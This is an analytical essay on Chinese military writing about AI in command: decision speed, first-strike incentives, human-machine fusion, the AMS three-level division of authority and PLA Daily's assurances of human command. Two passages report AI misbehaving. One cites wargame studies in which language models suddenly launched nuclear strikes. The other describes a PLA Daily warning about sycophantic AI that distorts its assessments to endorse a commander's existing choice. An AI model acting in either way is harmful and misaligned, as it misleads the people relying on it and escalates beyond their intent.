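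More automation can also make decisions worse. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, who doubt that simulations can forecast a war, add that wargames became less effective as computers did more of the work and people intervened less. They point out that the best-known successes, such as the games that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor, predate computers. This is thin evidence, because people remember the old wargames that worked and forget the rest. Still, Hu and Wang are right that a computer model handles only the possibilities its designers put into it.

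### Good enough, in time

Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) take uncertainty more seriously in their argument for speed, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published in *PLA Daily* on 24 November. The newspaper lists no institution for either author. They argue that the number of variables in intelligentized war grows exponentially and that the best plan keeps changing as the enemy responds. Commanders should therefore look for a satisfactory plan instead of an optimal one, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". AI would quickly list the possible plans and estimate each one's chance of success and cost, and the commander would favour the most adaptable.

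If enemy troops will arrive in five minutes, a plan with a 70 per cent chance of success that is ready in one minute is worth more than a plan with an 80 per cent chance that is ready in ten. Zhang and Meng's case for speed is better than Zhu Xiaoqian's because it requires the machine only to find a workable plan in time, whereas Zhu hopes that algorithms will produce optimal plans.

They also want commanders to stop relying on a single prediction of the enemy's move. Software would estimate how likely each move is, and commanders would distribute their forces accordingly. But the PLA lacks the combat data to check these probabilities. A program could give a plan a 70 per cent chance of success when the true chance was 40 per cent, and nobody would discover the error until the plan failed.

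Zhang and Meng think that there will be too much information on the future battlefield, and that algorithms will have to filter out the noise. Li Shihua's group expects commanders to have too little information. Both can be right, since an army may have thousands of images of one valley and none of the valley where the enemy is. But a filter that removes whatever looks anomalous or irrelevant could also remove the only sign that the enemy is somewhere else.

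### Does the PLA overestimate AI?

In *Joint Force Quarterly*, published by the US National Defense University Press, Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reports on a survey of about 370 articles. Of these, 132 refer to intelligentization, and 40 discuss AI in military decision-making. Many of the articles predict that AI will speed up commanders' decisions. Some predict three phases, in which AI first improves human decisions, then plans whole operations and finally dominates decision-making in battle.

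Takagi found that PLA writers are well aware of the risks, including biased training data, enemy deception, weapons that escape control and fighting that moves faster than political leaders can respond. One argument is that AI would have to learn within minutes or even seconds to keep up with a battle, and that only quantum computers could provide enough computing power. The timing example leaves out this learning time. A trained program may decide in a millisecond, but if the enemy does something new, the program may need retraining before its decisions are any good.

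Takagi concludes that the PLA is betting on AI despite knowing these problems, because it expects AI to create a new form of war whose rules it can set. The PLA could be repeating the mistake of the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet and others, who expected in the 1920s that bombers would win wars on their own. But the bet could also succeed. Takagi points out that Germany worked out its theory of armoured warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, and used it to defeat France in 1940.

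The survey covers only *PLA Daily*, so it is weak evidence about the AMS in particular. Some of the technical objections are also out of date. In 2023 writers complained that ChatGPT couldn't update its knowledge in real time and gave random answers on military subjects outside its training data. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes the enthusiasts of 2023 look less rash about what AI can do, but it doesn't resolve the objection about deception.

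### Striking first

In May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned in *PLA Daily*, again with no institution listed, that AI could make war more likely even if it speeds up decisions without making them less accurate. When AI speeds up one side's decisions, the other side has less time to respond, and each becomes more inclined to attack first to avoid a disadvantage. In the timing example, a country with the 142-second loop might fear that an opponent with the 22-second loop could destroy its weapons before it had decided to use them, which would give it a reason to fire early in a crisis. The faster country, knowing this, would have a reason to fire even earlier.

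Xu and Yang expect every great power to adopt AI before it is reliable, because none dares to fall behind. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma.

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI on a par with human intelligence) in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. Both work at the PLA National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, not at the AMS, and Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They accept that AGI would make fewer mistakes than people, but argue that its accuracy could make leaders overconfident and that its opacity would surround them with an "artificial intelligence fog". They also argue that AGI would favour the attacker, so the best defence would be to strike first.

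Rong and Hu also cite wargame research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. This research is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than those tested. Their argument about the advantage of attacking doesn't depend on the research, because the argument would apply even to an AI that never malfunctioned. They want AI to remain under human control, but expect it to disrupt ideas of war far more than mechanization or informatization did.

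One reply is that AI could give leaders more time to think. In the timing example, a side that automates observation and analysis but still takes 260 seconds overall can spend 238 seconds deciding instead of 120. Governments could use AI this way in a crisis only if they trusted their opponents not to use it to attack sooner.

Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), offer another reply in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*. They agree that AI speeds up Boyd's loop, but argue that it strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence without undermining the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. A country whose nuclear missiles would survive an attack doesn't need to rush, however fast its enemy decides. This is a serious answer for nuclear war, but it doesn't remove the temptation to strike first with conventional weapons. It also depends on the missiles surviving, and in the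 automated war that Xu and Yang imagine, AI rapidly locks on to targets including missile silos.

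## Human-machine fusion and the commander's authority

As combat gets faster, an army must settle which decisions to leave to people. Most Chinese theorists answer with some form of human-machine fusion, which joins human judgement and machine computation in one process of command or combat. CNA found human-machine teaming in 34 of the 52 Chinese articles in its survey covering October 2017 to December 2020. Chinese writers use different terms for it. Iida lists three Chinese expressions for joint decision-making in the Japanese original of the paper, and treats the inconsistent vocabulary as a sign that the PLA had reached no consensus on how people and AI should share command.

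Theorists apply the idea of human-machine fusion to three arrangements that assign authority differently: AI that advises a commander, crewed and uncrewed units that fight side by side, and a decision-maker that is part human and part machine.

### Advisers and partners

Zhou Guohui and colleagues describe AI as an adviser to the commander. They call it the battlefield's "all-source analyst" and expect it to find patterns in data, draw up and rank plans, and run the plans in a simulator before any troops move. The commander gets better analysis and plans but still makes the choice.

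In units that mix people and machines, the machines do some of the fighting. According to Iida, Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao wrote in July 2019 that people and machines would change from master and servant to partners. That December, Gao Dongming, whom Iida places at the AMS, and Zhou Xiaocheng predicted that drones would find targets, tell friend from foe, make the best decision and strike on their own.

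The equipment lagged well behind. An April 2023 article in *PLA Daily* describes uncrewed platforms as fairly weak in performance and low in autonomy. According to the article, drones should come close to crewed aircraft in speed, altitude and manoeuvrability, hold their place in a formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from the crewed aircraft. A drone can be a good partner in this sense without helping to make the plan, like a junior pilot flying on the leader's wing.

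### The command brain

In *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2020, Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen proposed a much bolder idea, a merged human-machine decision-maker. They describe the command systems of informatized warfare as external tools that collect, manage, process and transmit information to help the commander decide. In intelligentized warfare, they argue, AI would take part in every stage of command. The system would fuse with the human brain to form a "command brain" (*zhihui danao*), an extension of the commander's mind, and joint human-machine decisions would become the main way to command.

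Iida gives employers for many other authors but names no institution for any of the three, so the command brain can't count as AMS theory. One of the two authors who doubted in 2020 that simulations can forecast a war was also named Hu Jianwen. If this is the same person, Hu's interest in fusion didn't depend on believing that computers can predict battles.

The difference between a tool and an extension probably lies in how the commander and the software work together, since nothing in Iida's summary suggests a physical link to the commander's brain. With a tool, the commander asks where the enemy's tanks are, and the software shows them on a map. An extension might, before being asked, choose which tanks to show, sketch some responses and drop those that resemble plans the commander rejected last week. Afterwards, the commander would find it hard to separate their own part of the decision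 from the software's.

Such a system needs a rule for when the commander's judgment conflicts with the software's recommendation. Suppose the commander wants to hold a bridge, but the software rates withdrawal as much safer. The command brain is only advisory if the commander's decision stands, but the commander has lost authority if the software's recommendation prevails. Iida's account of the article contains no such rule.

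A week earlier, Xu and Yang had published a companion article with Fu Wanjuan on what intelligentized warfare leaves unchanged. In CNA's summary, they foresee people involved only at the top, supplying the software and data and setting the goals, while AI carries out the orders. This would partly settle who prevails, with people deciding what to achieve and machines deciding how. But a commander who only sets goals has far less to do than one who decides jointly with a machine throughout the battle. Yang had taken a different position in October 2019, giving AI a direct role in combat but only an auxiliary one in command.

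### The Academy's three levels

AMS researchers Yuan Yi, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun proposed a plainer division of authority in *PLA Daily* on 18 April 2019. The English version of Iida's paper spells Yuan Yi's name "Yuan Yun", which is almost certainly a translation error. The Japanese original prints the given name as 芸, which is the Japanese form of the Chinese character 艺 (*yi*) but also a separate Chinese character pronounced *yun*.

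The three authors sort decisions by level of war. The campaign level, between a single battle and the whole war, covers a series of connected operations.

| Level | Decisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Selecting targets and permitting attacks, as in air, missile and network defence | AI, unless the case is politically sensitive, has a special objective or arises in a complex environment |
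| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | People, with part of their authority passing to AI |
| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and end a war, control of weapons that can kill on a large scale | People, with AI only assisting |

The authors favour trusting machines at the tactical level for the sake of speed, and they think the transfer of authority there is already accelerating. At the campaign level, they also expect AI to save labour. They would leave the final strategic decision to people even if AI improved dramatically, so their case for human control there can't rest on AI's current weaknesses. Iida reports no argument for it, but one possible argument is that a government choosing whether to start a war usually has days to think, so speed gives it little reason to hand the decision over.

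Target selection appears at both the tactical and the campaign level. A ship's computer makes a tactical choice when it picks which incoming missile to shoot first. Software that ranks an enemy's ports and bridges for a month of bombing is also selecting targets, but at the campaign level, where the authors would hand over only part of the authority to machines. Iida's summary does not specify which part.

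### An interception that could start a war

Suppose a Chinese destroyer is patrolling near Taiwan in a crisis, before anyone has fired. Its radar picks up a fast, low contact 90 seconds away, which could be an anti-ship missile or a foreign pilot making a close pass to show resolve. Yuan's group would let the machine fire because the task is air defence, but would also want a person to decide because the situation is politically sensitive.

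Either an officer or the software has to recognize that the exception applies. If the software does, it has made the political judgement that the authors want to keep for people. If an officer does, the system again has to wait for a slow human. In the earlier timing example, an officer who takes two minutes to decide is too late, while one who picks from prepared options in 30 seconds can still save the ship. But 30 seconds is too short to check whether the contact is a missile, so the officer will mostly be approving the software's identification.

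An admiral could decide before the ship sails when it may fire automatically. The rule might allow automatic fire at anything flying faster than a crewed aircraft can at that height, and require an officer's permission for everything else. Shooting down a missile kills nobody on the other side, so it is much less likely to start a war than shooting down a pilot. But many anti-ship missiles fly no faster than a jet, and the ship would have to wait for the officer's permission before firing at those.

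This makes the exception workable, but the scheme has a deeper weakness because it sorts decisions mainly by task, while the importance of a decision depends on its consequences. Yuan's group reserves the decision to start a war for people, but if the machine kills a pilot and the other side retaliates, a tactical system has in effect started one. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei recognized this danger in *PLA Daily* (2020), warning that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear, from the making of tactics up to strategic decisions.

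A stricter writer in CNA's survey wants commanders at all levels to personally decide when to begin operations and issue the orders, even if the weapons could eventually operate on their own. The destroyer's captain would then be responsible for switching on the automatic mode, and would have time to think before doing so.

### Decisions without people

Li Minghai of the National Defense University had gone much further in January 2019, three months before Yuan's group published its scheme. Li expected people and machines to share many decisions, with people making the high-level ones that call for artistry and machines processing the data. But Li thought AI would make strategic decisions without human involvement if neural networks advanced far enough.

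Li was predicting that AI would improve itself, not that it would become conscious. In the English version of Iida's paper, AI first deepens its "self-awareness", but the Japanese original says only that AI deepens itself, and CNA translates Li's phrase as "self-evolution".

Li was making a forecast and Yuan's group a recommendation, so both could be right. Armies might hand strategy to machines even though they shouldn't. If countries whose AI ran the whole war kept beating countries with human leaders, the losers would struggle to keep people in charge. Li points to AlphaGo's victory, but Go gives the player a fixed goal. A government at war has to decide whether an island is worth another ten thousand lives, and a program can't learn that by playing against itself.

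Other writers in CNA's survey lean towards Li. Chai Shan expected AI to run the OODA loop so quickly and well that it would replace people. He Lei wrote in August 2019 that autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could, but that people would remain behind the scenes as commanders and staff officers. CNA gives no affiliation for He, but if he is the Lieutenant General He Lei who was once a vice-president of the AMS, then even a senior AMS figure who expected so much replacement did not go as far as Li.

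The 2026 article in *China Military Science* by scholars from the Army Engineering University and the National University of Defense Technology is more cautious. InternetUA reports that it urges the PLA to strengthen joint human-machine decision-making, but the algorithms it describes would only advise commanders.

### Do people decide wars?

The belief that people must stay in charge is much older than military AI. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that people, not things, decide wars. *PLA Daily* (2023) repeated the principle in an article on people's war, Mao's doctrine of fighting by mobilizing the population. Some writers in CNA's survey cite Marxist and Maoist teaching directly. Wang Yang and Zuo Wentao argue that technology determines tactics but defeats an enemy only through human initiative. Others cite heroism and political conviction, or point to the PLA's history of beating stronger armies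 with better strategy.

Whether this contradicts the claim that human thought is too slow for battle depends on what "people decide" means. Mao was writing largely about popular support and morale, and in that sense his principle is compatible with fast machines. A population can sustain a long war, or refuse to, whether a person or a computer aims the air-defence missiles.

Some newer texts use the principle differently. A July 2019 article in *PLA Daily* argues that smart weapons don't reduce the human role, because people have transferred some of their own functions into the weapons, which extend the brain as well as the limbs. In a similar 2021 *PLA Daily* article, Li Shihua's group calls decisions based only on a commander's experience dull and slow, but describes the contest between intelligent systems as the ultimate contest of human intelligence.

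That removes the contradiction too easily. Like Wang Ronghui's argument from human invention, it would hold even if computers ran a war from start to finish, so it doesn't protect commanders' authority. The principle conflicts with the claim about slow human thought only if it means that commanders must make the decisions during the fighting. Theorists who hold both views then have to divide those decisions between commanders and machines, as Yuan's group does.

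Many writers in CNA's survey defend the commander's role by arguing that machines can't match human creativity or cunning. That defence gets weaker as AI improves, and AlphaGo had already surprised professional players with original moves in 2016. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) cites a 2025 *PLA Daily* article which argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument should last longer, because it would hold even if AI planned better than every general. But it is hard to hold commanders responsible for a decision that a machine made before they could review it, so the argument also favours giving them time to think.

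### How often *PLA Daily* promises human command

Jaehwan Lim measured how often this assurance appears in the newspaper. Lim selected about 57,000 articles dealing with AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 published in *PLA Daily* between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the total number of AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513.

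If all the articles with the assurance are AI articles, they rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of AI articles. Had that share stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have published about 117 of them in 2025, so roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from its publishing more about AI. Articles that link AI to command are a fairer comparison. They roughly tripled, while articles with the assurance grew 3.4-fold. Lim is right that enthusiasm for AI hasn't displaced the assurance, but the emphasis on it has barely grown relative to the coverage of AI in command.

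Lim searched the full text of the articles for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, without having a person or an automated classifier sort them. Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it used phrases such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". Lim acknowledges that the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain language and cannot replace a close reading. A search like this could count an article that merely describes American policy on autonomous weapons. It might even count the work of Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng, who used "people in the loop" to describe a kind of war they expected to disappear.

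Lim treats the articles as evidence of what the PLA has authorized, not of what officers privately believe. The counts cover the whole newspaper, so they can't show whether AMS authors insist on human authority more than other contributors do.

### Missing commanders and flattering machines

Lim argues that the PLA is insisting on experienced commanders just as it runs out of them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim says they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remained, Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim sees both the purges and the turn to AI as responses to Xi's distrust of the PLA's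 competence, with Xi removing commanders and hoping that machines will compensate.

Later events support the part about the purges. By late September the Politburo had expelled both men from the Party and the military, and key posts were still vacant, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). *China’s Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Zhang Shengmin, who led the purges, has joined the Politburo.

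The link to AI is more doubtful. Lim infers Xi's motives from timing, but Xi called for faster military intelligentization in October 2017, long before the current purge. Xi is also replacing commanders with other commanders. New full generals had taken over key commands by August 2026, although acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The American research organization CNA found no article in its survey that proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", a PLA slogan about officers who can't, for example, judge a situation or make operational decisions. This finding doesn't refute Lim, because the survey ended in 2020 and an officer would be unwise to publish such a proposal.

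Whatever the motive, the vacancies matter for the AMS scheme because the officers who fill the top posts exercise the human judgement Yuan's group wants to preserve. An inexperienced commander may have the final say but be unable to tell when the machine is wrong.

On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned about AI that endorses its users' mistakes. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article attributes the fault to how developers train models and to user feedback. Such a system can distort its assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the user has already made. According to the article, tactical and strategic miscalculation is likely to increase as the PLA brings generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming.

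Suppose a commander is 60 per cent sure that an enemy convoy will turn north rather than south. If an independent analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees, the commander can be about 86 per cent sure. Agreement from a program that always agrees with the commander provides no information, so the figure should stay at 60. A commander who treats the program's agreement like the analyst's will be overconfident and may send the whole force north.

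The commander in this example keeps full authority, so a rule that people make the final decision doesn't help. A better safeguard would be to get the machine's assessment before the commander reveals a view. Staff could do that with a machine that served as a separate adviser, but they could hardly do it with a command brain that had followed the commander's thinking from the start.
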